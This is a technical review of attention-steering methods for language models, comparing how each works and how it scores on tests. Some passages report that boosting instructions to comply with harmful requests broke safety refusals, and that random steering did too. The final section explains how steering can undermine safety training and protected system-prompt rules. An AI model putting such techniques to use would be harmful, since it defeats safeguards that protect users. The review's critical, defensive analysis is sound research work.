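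SpotLight has to compute the attention weights before it can choose the bias, and then compute them again. In Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests on two 8-billion-parameter models, average run times rose by 3% to 33%, depending on the model and dataset. The method also uses more memory because it rules out some caching optimisations.

### InstABoost

Guardieiro and colleagues propose the simplest rule, InstABoost, which adds the same constant $B$ to the instruction's scores in every head and layer. The user chooses only the multiplier $e^B$, which Guardieiro and colleagues tuned between 1 and 20 on separate examples for each task. They argue that users don't need to select heads, because a moderate constant changes little in heads that barely attend to the instruction.

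The table shows what the three rules do to heads with different starting masses.

| Mass before steering | InstABoost, $e^B=10$ | SpotLight, target 0.30 | PASTA, $\alpha=0.01$, if it steers the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

InstABoost mostly strengthens heads that already attended to the instruction. SpotLight leaves those heads unchanged and makes the largest changes in heads that gave the instruction little or no attention. Under SpotLight, for example, a head that tracks matching brackets would put almost a quarter of its attention on the instruction.

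Steering can also slow a model down. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention never stores the full table of weights, so a method that edits this table has to use slower code. Zeng and colleagues put the slowdown at up to 2.4 times and consider it unavoidable for attention steering. In principle, a constant bias $B$ can be added without editing the table. Every query gets one extra component equal to 1, and every key gets one equal to $B\sqrt{d}$ if it belongs to the instruction and 0 otherwise. The scaled dot product then adds exactly $B$ to the scores for instruction keys.

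A bias can also fail to reach part of the model. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) studied a model that writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. They added a constant bias to the image tokens of a nearby vehicle. This changed the path but never the text, which made the reasoning look robust. When they logged every attention call, they found that the text stage used a fast routine with no mask for their code to edit, so they had never steered that stage.

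### SEKA and other edits to keys and values

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, change the keys of marked tokens before the model computes any scores, which works with fast attention software. With a single projection matrix $P$ and a gain $g$, their method, SEKA, amounts to

$$k'_j=k_j+g\,P\,k_j,\qquad s'_{ij}=s_{ij}+\frac{g\;q_i^{\top}P\,k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

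$P$ selects the directions in a token's key that reflect whether the token is relevant. To find them, the researchers used sentences such as "The portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds". They paired each sentence with a question it answers, an unrelated question, or no question, and recorded the keys at the answer word ("capital"). A singular value decomposition then gave the main directions shared by the keys with and without the relevant question. The full method adds a second projection, built from the prompts with unrelated questions. It steers only heads whose keys differed by more than a set amount between relevant and unrelated questions, and most of these heads are in the middle and late layers.

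SEKA's bias depends on both the query and the key, so it can be negative. If the relevance directions contribute 3 to a token's score, a gain of 0.5 adds 1.5. If they contribute −1 for a different query, the same gain lowers the score by 0.5, and the marked token loses attention. SEKA therefore relies on well-chosen directions and heads. On a pronoun-rewriting test, Qwen3-4B scored 93.3 with SEKA and 90.5 without steering. It scored 88.7 with random directions, and only 37.0 with random directions in all heads.

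SEKA adds much less running time than PASTA. On texts averaging 4,362 tokens, SEKA added 0.03 seconds to a 0.55-second run, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds. A SEKA variant that mixes four sets of directions, depending on the query at the end of the prompt, added 0.27 seconds.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, multiply the instruction's keys by 100. This also multiplies the instruction tokens' attention scores by 100, so a score of 0.1 becomes 10 and a score of −0.1 becomes −10. The token with the positive score may then dominate the head's attention, while the token with the negative score is practically masked. Once the edit is this large, increasing the multiplier further should change little, which fits their finding that performance stayed stable for multipliers from 10 to 100,000. They therefore adjust the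 strength by changing how many layers they steer.

Zeng and colleagues multiply the instruction's value vectors instead of changing the attention weights. If the instruction receives 0.05 of a head's attention and the multiplier is 10, the head's output becomes 0.5 times the instruction's average value vector plus 0.95 times that of the other text. Boosting attention to the instruction tenfold and renormalizing would give 0.34 and 0.66 instead. Both outputs point in the same direction, but the first is 45% longer because the other text keeps its full contribution. They apply this method to heads in which a conflicting user request adds more to the logit of the model's first output token than the system's instruction does.

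### Where the extra attention comes from

Adding a bias moves attention from some tokens to others, and the tokens that lose attention may not be the ones the experimenter intended. *Inherited Heads* (2026) examines this in Ultravox, a model that takes speech as input, by steering 100 heads towards one of six audio segments. With $B=2$, 82.1% of the attention that the chosen segment gained came from the other five segments. At a larger bias, 17.3% came from those segments, 41.6% from the text prompt and 41.2% from the attention sink. Steering accuracy had stopped improving by $B=5$, when most of the segment's added attention already came from the prompt and the sink.

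In a single head with fixed inputs, every unmarked token loses the same fraction of its weight, so the share of the gain that comes from each token doesn't depend on $B$. The shift probably comes from different heads responding at different strengths. If a head starts with 0.2 of its attention on the chosen segment, that share rises to 0.65 at $B=2$, while a share of 0.001 in another head rises only to 0.007. At $B=5$, the second head's share reaches 0.13. If such a head normally keeps most of its attention on the sink, a strong bias makes it write content to the residual stream that it otherwise wouldn't.

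### Instructions and context as competing rules

Guardieiro and colleagues predict what a boost does to the output using Logicbreaks, an existing mathematical framework that treats a transformer layer as applying rules. A rule has a condition and a conclusion, such as "if the question is in Spanish, answer in Spanish". The model keeps a list of facts, each true or false. At every step, attention selects the rules whose conditions hold and adds their conclusions to the list. Some rules come from the instruction, and the competing rules come from everything else, including the user's text and a record of each earlier step.

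The theory needs several assumptions:

- All rules whose conditions hold have the same attention score, and all other rules score lower by at least a margin $\lambda$.
- The bias $B$ is smaller than $\lambda$, so instruction rules that don't apply stay practically unread.
- A rule changes each fact by its attention weight times a fixed strength $c$. A fact counts as true if its value is at least 2/3 and as false if it is at most 1/3.

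If $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply, each instruction rule has a weight of $e^B/D$ and each competing rule a weight of $1/D$, where $D=me^B+k$. Suppose a competing rule tries to erase a true fact by subtracting $\kappa$ from it. Leaving out a small error term, the fact's value can fall to $1-\kappa c/D$. To count as false it has to reach 1/3, so the rule fails unless

$$\kappa\ \ge\ \frac{2D}{3c}$$

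Without the boost, $D$ is only $m+k$. The boost therefore raises the strength that the opposing rule needs by a factor of

$$\frac{me^{B}+k}{m+k}$$

With one instruction rule, nine competing rules and $B=2$, the factor is (7.39 + 9)/10, or 1.64. This is the denominator of the mass formula with $p=m/(m+k)=0.1$. Each competing rule's weight shrinks by a factor of 1.64, so a competing rule has to be 1.64 times as strong to have the same effect.

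The same factor applies to a competing rule meant to insert a false fact. Cancelling the conclusion of an instruction rule is harder because the boost both strengthens that rule and weakens the rule opposing it. If $c=10$ in the example, the strength required to cancel the conclusion rises from 0.67 to 6.8.

A fixed boost protects an instruction less when more rules compete with it. With 999 competing rules instead of nine, the factor is only 1.006. The record of earlier steps counts as competing rules, so the theory predicts that the protection will weaken as the output gets longer.

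### The predicted cost

The competing rules also include the user's question and the documents needed to answer it, and the boost shrinks their weights by the same factor. A single context rule is guaranteed to establish a new fact only if $c/D$ is at least 2/3 (again leaving out the error term). In the example with $c=10$, this value is 1 without the boost and 0.61 with $B=2$. So the bias that makes it 1.64 times as hard for opposing rules to succeed is also too large to guarantee that needed context gets through. The guarantee ends at $B=1.79$, and above $B=3.04$ the fact is certain to be lost. Guardieiro and colleagues expect the model to then follow the instruction but ignore the question.

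They give a similar warning for SpotLight, but their proof assumes that SpotLight reaches its target, which it normally doesn't. If the emphasized tokens start with 5% of the attention and the target is 90%, the proof implies that at most 10% is left for the context, whereas SpotLight's actual formula leaves 51%.

The second assumption suggests another reason SpotLight could make a model focus too much on the instruction. A head with an attention mass of 0.0001 on the instruction is like a set of rules that don't apply. InstABoost's largest multiplier, 20, corresponds to a bias of 3.0, which raises that head's mass only to 0.002. SpotLight with a target of 0.30 adds a bias of 8.0, so the head attends to the instruction whether or not it is relevant. The theory's version of SpotLight doesn't have this problem because it counts only rules that apply.

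### The test on a small reasoner

Guardieiro and colleagues tested the theory on a small model trained to draw conclusions from artificial logical rules. They appended text designed to make the model forget a fact or suppress a rule, and repeated this text to strengthen the attack. These attacks needed more repetitions to succeed when $B$ was larger. Repeating text meant to insert false facts didn't reliably insert them, but it made the model's answers depend less and less on the original input. A larger $B$ slowed this effect. Without any attack, accuracy fell only from 99.6% at $B=0$ to 99.3% at $B=2.5$.

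These results support the predicted direction of the effect. If every copy of an attack is equally strong, the algebra above also implies that the number of copies needed should grow by a factor of $(me^B+k)/(m+k)$, where $k$ excludes the copies themselves. The researchers report that the curves shifted but don't compare the shifts with this factor.

The small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that boosting does little harm. The prompts without attacks probably contained no rules except the boosted ones, so there was little other useful context for boosting to suppress. The theory predicts no extra loss of accuracy when the user supplies only facts and no rules.

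### From separate rules to deep networks

The theory gives each rule its own row that stays separate from the others. In a deep model, relay tokens also pass the instruction along, and boosting attention changes those paths too.

Suppose a relay token gives the instruction 5% of its attention in an early layer, and the answer position later gives the relay token 20% and the instruction 5%. The relay route then carries 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, of the instruction's content. A tenfold boost to the instruction in both layers raises the relay token's attention to the instruction to 34% and lowers the answer position's attention to the relay token to 14%. The relay route now carries 4.8%, almost five times as much, although the relay token received no boost.

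The boost can also backfire if it starts only after the model has processed the prompt, because the relay tokens' content is then fixed and they can only lose attention. Suppose the answer position gives 5% of its attention to the instruction and 45% to relay tokens. Reading the relay tokens adds 1 to the logit of the intended answer per unit of weight, while reading the instruction directly adds only 0.2, because the relay tokens already encode what the instruction implies. Together they add 0.46 to the logit before a tenfold boost and 0.38 after it. The theory excludes such cases because its instruction rules never count against their own conclusions and no competing rule supports those conclusions more strongly.

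Nagendra Prasad and colleagues measured how the effect of a boost builds up over layers. Biasing the first 8 of their driving model's 36 layers moved the planned path by an average of 2.0 cm, while biasing all 36 moved it by 67.6 cm, more than any smaller block of neighbouring layers did. The mass formula is the same in every layer, so it can't explain this difference, and the researchers don't claim that it predicts how far the path moves.

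They also varied the size of the bias in 50 simulated lane-change scenarios, steering only the last 8 layers. The average displacement grew with each increase in the bias, reaching about 17 cm at $B=4$. The effect varied widely between scenarios, and the largest sideways shift was about 140 cm. They had to use the same random seed with and without steering to detect these effects, because changing the seed alone moved the path by an average of 3.23 metres.

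When the marked vehicle stayed ahead of the car, the path tended to move towards it. Boosting attention to a hazard in order to avoid it might therefore have the opposite effect. The bias makes the vehicle more prominent in the planner's input, but the planner's trained weights determine how the path responds.

Kang and Kim deal with this uncertainty by checking the output. At each step, their method checks how probable the steered model's preferred token is under the unsteered model. If the unsteered model's first choice has a probability of 0.60, the steered token must have a probability of at least 0.30 under that model. Otherwise, the method halves the number of steered layers and tries again, first dropping the layers whose steering disturbed the rest of the network least. This limits how far any single token can depart from the model's normal behaviour, without requiring a theory of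 how the boost spreads.

### Strengthening a route and cutting one

A mask fails to exclude a text if it leaves even one route open. A boost doesn't need to cover every route, because strengthening one can be enough to change the answer, and the routes it misses usually still carry the instruction. Relay tokens let information from a masked text through, but they often help when the goal is to emphasise the text.

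Masking sets an attention weight to zero whatever its starting value, but boosting it with a bias $B$ raises it to a value that depends on the starting mass, which differs between heads, positions and prompts. Because attention weights sum to one, boosting the instruction also reduces the weight on all other tokens. As $B$ grows without limit, the instruction's total weight in each steered head approaches one, and the weight on everything else, including the question, approaches zero.

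Guardieiro and colleagues' theorem therefore supports directional control, but only under its assumptions. An opposing rule that is too weak to override the instruction without a boost is also too weak with one. The theorem gives a number within its abstract model, but nobody can count the applicable rules in a real prompt or measure the strength of each, so it doesn't give quantitative control over a language model's probabilities. It also implies that boosting cannot exclude competing rules, because each keeps a weight of $1/D$ and a strong enough one can still override the instruction, however large the bias.

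## How well does attention steering work in tests?

Raising attention to an instruction often makes a language model follow it more reliably, but on many tasks the instruction works just as well without steering. The gains are largest when the model would otherwise ignore the instruction or follow a competing passage. Strong steering can also make a model follow the instruction but get the rest of the task wrong.

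### Fifteen tasks on one model

Guardieiro and colleagues tested InstABoost, which adds the same constant to an instruction's attention scores in every head, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In six tasks, the instruction was to express an emotion while answering questions. In four, it was to answer as if seeking power or wealth. Two tasks had instructions to comply with harmful requests, one to complete offensive text politely, and two to answer factual questions correctly.

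They compared InstABoost with plain instructions, PASTA, SpotLight and five activation-steering methods. Four of the five add a vector to the model's internal states. The vector comes from a classifier that separates good and bad examples (Linear), the average difference between them (DiffMean), or the main direction of variation in the good examples (PCAct) or in the differences (PCDiff). The fifth, Projection, removes the average difference from the internal states. The table shows success rates in percent.

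| Method | Emotion | Power or wealth | Harmful requests | Politeness | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 59 |
| Plain instruction | 69 | 86 | 0 | 64 | 63 |
| InstABoost | 88 | 93 | 59 | 62 | 63 |
| SpotLight | 93 | 79 | 3 | 58 | 58 |
| PASTA | 82 | 89 | 0 | 58 | 56 |
| Linear | 27 | 58 | 66 | 48 | 59 |
| DiffMean | 53 | 2 | 1 | 21 | 58 |
| PCAct | 4 | 32 | 1 | 28 | 54 |
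| PCDiff | 5 | 59 | 17 | 30 | 52 |
| Projection | 5 | 23 | 41 | 40 | 57 |

(The paper's summary table mislabels PCAct and PCDiff, so those two rows are averages of its results for single tasks.)

InstABoost clearly improved on the plain instruction in five of the 15 tasks. Success rose from 50% to 92% for fear, from 38% to 66% for joy and from 60% to 94% for sadness. On the two sets of harmful requests, it rose from zero to 64% and 52%. On the other ten tasks, the margins of error overlap. The plain instruction already reached 98% for disgust and 100% for surprise, which left little room to improve. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model scored 52% with no instruction, with an instruction to answer correctly, and with that instruction boosted, since extra attention to such an instruction can't supply a fact that the model hasn't learned.

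Guardieiro and colleagues conclude that InstABoost matches or outperforms all the alternatives. This is roughly true overall, but other methods beat it on individual tasks. DiffMean reached 90% for joy, SpotLight reached 100% for anger (against InstABoost's 78%), and Linear reached 80% on the first set of harmful requests.

The tuning also favoured InstABoost. The researchers chose its multiplier separately for each task, from a range that started at 1, which means no steering. On tasks where boosting did harm, they could therefore use the plain instruction alone. PASTA used the same strength and the same set of heads for all tasks.

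The results on harmful requests need particular caution. An attempt counted as a success if a safety classifier judged the output harmful, even if the model didn't do what the user asked. In one published sample, the user asked for a hacking tutorial, and the boosted model said it was a malicious actor who wanted to hack a bank but gave no tutorial. The summary table also lists a method called "Random", presumably a vector with a random direction, that succeeded on 83% of these requests. The paper doesn't report this method's results on individual tasks, but if the figure is right, random changes broke the model's refusals more often than any deliberate method did.

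### Fluency, relevance and a second model

An automated judge rated fluency from 0 to 2. On the emotion tasks, the average was 1.76 for plain instructions, 1.81 for PASTA, 1.74 for InstABoost, 1.42 for SpotLight, 1.20 for DiffMean and 1.00 for Linear. InstABoost reduced fluency only slightly on average, although for sadness it scored 1.48, compared with 1.82 for the plain instruction.

The judge also rated whether each answer addressed the question. Guardieiro and colleagues plotted relevance against steering strength for the sadness task and one of the power tasks, and the relevance of SpotLight's answers fell steeply on both as steering strength increased. With a target attention mass of 0.4, its answer to "How do you define art?" described the model's deep sadness and never mentioned art. The main comparison used targets of at most 0.3, so this example is outside the tuned range. InstABoost's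 answers stayed on topic even at a multiplier of 19.

In a repeat of the 15 tasks with Gemma-7b-it, InstABoost raised success on the emotion tasks from 89% to 99%, and on the two sets of harmful requests from 6% to 73% and from 10% to 57%. It again made no real difference on factual questions. On the politeness task it did slightly worse than the plain instruction, at 54% against 59%.

Success on individual tasks was hard to predict. With Gemma, boosting attention to the instruction to answer "as if you were seeking wealth" raised success on open questions from 38% to 84%. When "power" replaced "wealth" in the same sentence, success went from 36% to 34%.

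### PASTA and SEKA on newer models

PASTA's developers reported in 2023 that it improved LLaMA-7B's accuracy by 22% on average. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested PASTA and their own method, SEKA, which edits the keys of marked tokens instead of the attention weights, on five newer models. One task was to rewrite biographies, replacing "he" and "she" with "they". The table gives scores out of 100, with PASTA's taken from the best of three configurations.

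| Model | No steering | Asterisks around the instruction | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.5 | 93.9 | 94.6 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 98.2 | 98.7 | 90.9 | 98.5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 35.3 | 32.5 | 66.4 | 81.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 95.0 | 96.4 | 68.0 | 97.2 |

PASTA nearly doubled the smaller Gemma model's score but lowered the larger one's by 27 points. SEKA improved all five models, but only Gemma3-4B gained much. In the Qwen models, putting asterisks around the instruction worked about as well as SEKA. Li and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier findings that language models don't respond to such marks. A steering method that looked impressive on a 2023 model may therefore add little to a newer one that already responds to emphasis.

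Another test examined whether steering can direct a model to a region of a long text. Each prompt held 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Models usually find the answer less often when it is in the middle. Applying SEKA to the middle passages raised accuracy there substantially, and the middle could become the best position instead of the worst. Applying SEKA to all the passages sometimes made the drop in the middle slightly worse. PASTA generally lowered accuracy below that of the unsteered model, whichever passages it highlighted.

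The improvement depended on steering the right number of heads, which varied with model size. It also depended on knowing roughly where the answer was, and a user with a long document often doesn't know that.

### When two messages contradict each other

Zhang, Wang and colleagues make the strongest claim for control in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, which says that tiny shifts in attention scores can "deterministically flip" a model's choice among contradictory messages. In their experiment, a long irrelevant text contained three conflicting statements of a password, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The model normally preferred the first. As the researchers increased a bias on the second statement's attention scores from 1.0 to 2.0, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%. The probability of "Yin" fell until "Vin" overtook it.

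This is good evidence of directional control. "Deterministically" is too strong, though, because a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would give a different answer 60% of the time. The experiment also doesn't show that the size of the effect is predictable. If the researchers added the bias to the scores, as in their formula, increasing it by 1.0 multiplied the odds of attending to the second statement by about 2.7 in a head with fixed inputs. The odds of "Vin" roughly quadrupled, and the method provides no way to calculate that increase from the change in attention.

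The output is unusually easy to steer when two messages contradict each other. Both answers are already plausible, and each depends on a different part of the text, so shifting attention between those parts favours one answer. Li and colleagues' results allow a comparison with prompts that lack such a conflict. Their CounterFact test states an old fact and a new one, then checks whether the model assigns the new one a higher probability. Their Bias in Bios test gives a person's occupation followed by distracting career details, then asks for the occupation.

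| Model | Conflicting facts: without and with SEKA | Occupation: without and with SEKA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 → 99.0 | 79.8 → 91.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 → 99.1 | 76.1 → 88.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 → 98.9 | 85.2 → 90.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.0 → 98.0 | 89.9 → 92.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | 45.3 → 98.9 | 91.3 → 93.0 |

SEKA removed more than 95% of the errors when the facts conflicted, but only 20% to 55% of the errors about occupations. The two smaller Qwen models still scored 95% and 96% on the conflicting facts when random directions replaced the learned ones in the same heads. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how precisely a method can steer.

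Zhang and colleagues tested attention steering without contradictory messages, using 50 school maths problems that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had got wrong by misreading the question. In one problem, 20% of 20 dance students took contemporary dance and 25% of the remaining students took jazz. The model calculated 25% of all 20 students. When the researchers raised attention to the word "remaining", it calculated 25% of 16 and reached the right answer. Similar attention biases corrected 45 of the 50 answers.

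This shows that steering can help a model use information it has overlooked. But the researchers picked each word by hand, knowing which detail the model had misread, and the result counts only wrong answers that steering corrected. It doesn't show how often the same biases would make a correct answer wrong, or whether boosting other words in the same problem would also have helped.

They also ran an optimiser that looks for the biases that best support a given answer. It learns one bias $\alpha_i$ for each token in the prompt, shared by all heads and layers, by minimising

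$$-\log p(\text{answer}\mid\alpha)+\lambda\sum_i\sigma(\alpha_i)$$

where the second term, with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, discourages large biases. The researchers use the result as a measure of each token's importance. In a text of about 1,000 tokens with a single password, 42% of this importance fell on the parts of the prompt that mattered, twice as much as with the next best method. At 10,000 tokens, in two other models, the figure was about 15%. Most of the importance went to irrelevant text, so a token's learned bias is only a rough guide to whether the answer depends on it. The paper's tests on sentiment and toxicity replace words in the prompt, so they aren't evidence about steering attention.

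### Masking distractions

Some researchers have tried to improve answers by reducing attention to irrelevant text. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that an irrelevant sentence can do nearly as much harm as a false one. Adding a sentence before "The capital of Germany is" that gave the capital as Munich lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 2.6. Adding one about computers performing simulations lowered it by 2.3.

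A few attention heads caused part of the effect. The irrelevant words drew attention away from the question, so these heads added less to the logit of "Berlin". The information they copied from the irrelevant words made other words more likely but had almost no direct effect on the logit of "Berlin". Stopping the heads from attending to the irrelevant words therefore helps because it removes the distracting content and the softmax redistributes the freed attention to the rest of the prompt.

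The researchers used simple factual prompts to choose about ten such heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. They then tested four other tasks, two in mathematics and two in answering questions from documents, and blocked those heads from reading the distracting context at the final position. Across four models with about 7 billion parameters, this recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distraction. The averages for individual tasks ranged from 49% to 63%.

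Masking more heads reduced the recovery, which fell to 31% with the 20 highest-scoring heads, some of which also read useful context. In the earlier tests with factual prompts, blocking all the heads in the middle layers raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. Replacing those heads' outputs with those from a run without the distraction restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit, but it also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of helpful context.

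The 57% is a net figure. If distraction causes 100 extra errors, a mask could achieve this recovery by fixing 57 of them without causing new ones, or by fixing 90 and causing 33 new ones. A user who relies on particular answers would much prefer the first mask.

Huynh and colleagues report both counts for their masks on irrelevant images. Applying the percentages given earlier to their 2,323 distraction errors and 4,118 undisturbed answers gives approximately these numbers:

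| Middle-layer mask | Errors repaired | Right answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens can't read the irrelevant images | 1,090 | 210 | +880 |
| Image tokens can't read earlier tokens | 230 | 2,350 | −2,120 |

For every wrong answer the second mask corrected, it made ten correct answers wrong. Counting only the corrections would have made it look like a modest improvement.

A mask is worth using when it repairs more answers than it breaks, which we can estimate from the two counts. The first mask repairs 47% of distraction errors and breaks 5% of right answers. In Huynh and colleagues' data, distraction had spoiled 36% of the answers that the model could otherwise get right, so the mask helped a great deal. If distraction had spoiled only 5%, the mask would, at the same rates, repair about 2.4 answers in 100 and break 4.8. It would break even if distraction spoiled about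 10%.

The mask also requires someone to label the irrelevant images in advance. With five irrelevant images, accuracy fell by 13.1 percentage points, and naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 points. Removing the other images after the model had correctly identified the relevant one restored accuracy completely, so someone who has the labels would usually do better to delete the irrelevant images than to mask them.

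For cases without labels, Huynh and colleagues trained the model to give the same answer distribution with and without irrelevant images. This raised accuracy with five distractors from 51.4% to 67.0% on a test that required the right answer for every ordering of the options. Ordinary training on the same examples raised it to 64.1%. Both kinds of training reduced attention from question tokens to the irrelevant images, although neither constrained attention directly.

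### Too much emphasis on the instruction

Kang and Kim measured over-focus by giving Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct maths problems with an instruction on how to format the answer. They ran PASTA and SpotLight with the recommended settings and with weaker settings that had worked best on another test.

| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9% | 87.1% |
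| PASTA | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, tuned | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, tuned | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% |

A test of format alone would have made PASTA and SpotLight look very successful, despite the damage they caused. Kang and Kim's own method, DIRECTER, avoids this damage by rejecting steered tokens to which the unsteered model assigns too low a probability. Adding the same check to PASTA and SpotLight also improved instruction following.

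Worked examples in the prompt did as well as DIRECTER here, without any steering. They helped less elsewhere, and lowered scores on two of three long-context tasks. Averaged over all the tests, the model scored 70.0 without steering, 71.2 with worked examples and 76.5 with DIRECTER. In an automated judge's ratings, DIRECTER left writing quality unchanged and raised the share of responses that achieved the prompt's main goal from 84.8% to 91.7%. It reduced generation speed by about 16%.

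DIRECTER's advantage was smaller on other models. On a set of instructions that a program can check, it raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score only from 61.3 to 61.6, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 81.6 to 83.5. Tuned SpotLight slightly outperformed DIRECTER on a 7-billion-parameter model, as did worked examples on a 3-billion-parameter model.

Part of the gain may also be unrelated to the instruction. On the same test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 77.5 without steering and 81.8 with DIRECTER. When Kang and Kim steered randomly chosen prompt tokens instead of the instruction, it scored 79.2, a rise of 1.7 points, or about 40% of DIRECTER's gain. The variation between random choices was large, at 1.1 points, so this share is uncertain. The result is still a reason to include random tokens as a control in every steering study, as in masking studies.

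The rejection rule limits how much DIRECTER can change a model's output. A steered token is accepted only if the unsteered model gives it at least half the probability of its first choice. Since the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, DIRECTER can't replace a first choice with a probability above two thirds.

Activation steering can cause a similar loss of focus by changing attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied methods that add a vector $r$ to a head's queries to produce a behaviour such as truthfulness. With strength $\lambda$, this changes the attention score of token $j$ by

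$$\frac{\lambda\,r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

How steering changes a token's attention depends on the token's key, so some tokens gain attention and others lose it. In ordinary reasoning and instruction tasks, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Steering moved attention from these tokens to less informative ones, and stronger steering moved more of it.

A vector added to the queries can steer the model only by changing relative attention scores, so preventing every such change would also prevent the steering. Luo and colleagues found that removing from the vector even the directions responsible for 20% of the variation in the keys largely eliminated the intended behaviour. Their method, SKOP, removes only the parts of the vector that move attention from the important tokens to the rest, and only in the heads where this happens most. It reduced the loss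 of performance on other tasks by a factor of 5 to 7 and kept more than 95% of the steering effect.

SKOP's results suggest that activation steering does less damage when it leaves the model's most important attention connections alone. This makes the contrast between attention steering and activation steering in Guardieiro and colleagues' comparison less clear-cut. However, Luo and colleagues studied vectors added to queries, while the five methods in the earlier comparison change the internal states between layers, which also alters keys and values.

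### Can anyone predict the effect in advance?

None of these researchers predicted how much an intervention would change a probability. They found a suitable strength by trial and error. Guardieiro and colleagues searched for a multiplier for each task, and Li and colleagues searched for the number of heads to steer. Most then reported success rates, which can stay the same despite large changes in probability if the answer doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues measured probabilities, but they plotted them after running the experiment rather than predicting them from the bias.

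Kukreja and colleagues come closer to graded control. They mixed the outputs of their selected heads with those from a run without the distraction, and the correct answer's logit recovered more as the share of the clean output increased. This relationship is useful for tuning, but it doesn't show how large the effect will be on a new prompt.

There is much better evidence that steering shifts outputs in the intended direction on average. InstABoost improved average results for emotions, personas and harmful requests on both models, and SEKA improved results on conflicting facts for all five models. For a particular prompt, even the direction is uncertain. Huynh and colleagues' better mask still turned one right answer in 20 into a wrong one, and PASTA's effect on the pronoun task changed sign between two models of the same family.

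Almost none of these experiments are designed to completely block the model from reading part of its input. Boosting attention to an instruction leaves all the other text readable, and so does masking ten heads out of about a thousand.

The comparisons of attention-steering methods used open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, since steering requires access to a model's internals. It is unknown whether much larger models would respond the same way. They may follow plain instructions so well that steering has little to add, as with asterisks and Qwen3-14B, or they may have more routes for other text to counteract a boost.

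The prompts were also simpler than many in real use. Guardieiro and colleagues used instructions of one to three sentences and say it is unclear whether the method would work with longer ones. Kang and Kim had another model rewrite the prompts for their main test of instruction following, to separate the instructions from the task. Kukreja and colleagues didn't test code, conversations with several turns, or text written to attack the model. InstABoost, SEKA and DIRECTER each beat PASTA in their developers' tests, but those tests didn't compare the three with one another.

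### Safety rules

A developer might want to boost a rule in the system prompt, such as "never reveal the password", so that users can't override it. Only one of Guardieiro and colleagues' 15 tasks, the politeness task, resembles such a rule, and boosting did no better there than the plain instruction on either model. Their large gains came from boosting instructions to comply with harmful requests. Attention steering strengthens whatever text someone marks, so anyone who can choose that text can use steering against the model's safety training.

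A high average success rate is also not enough for a safety rule. If the model followed a boosted rule 98% of the time, it would still break the rule 200 times in 10,000 requests, and attackers would look for the prompts that make it fail. DIRECTER's safeguard against over-focus would be a weakness here. If the unsteered model gives a rule-breaking token a probability of 0.9, DIRECTER allows that token.

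Boosting could still reduce how often a model breaks a rule, if developers test it on their own model and prompts, including hostile prompts, and count the useful answers it spoils. Kang and Kim recommend combining their method with content filters and continuous monitoring. Leaving the password out of the prompt is safest, because the model can still read it even when the rule against revealing it is boosted.
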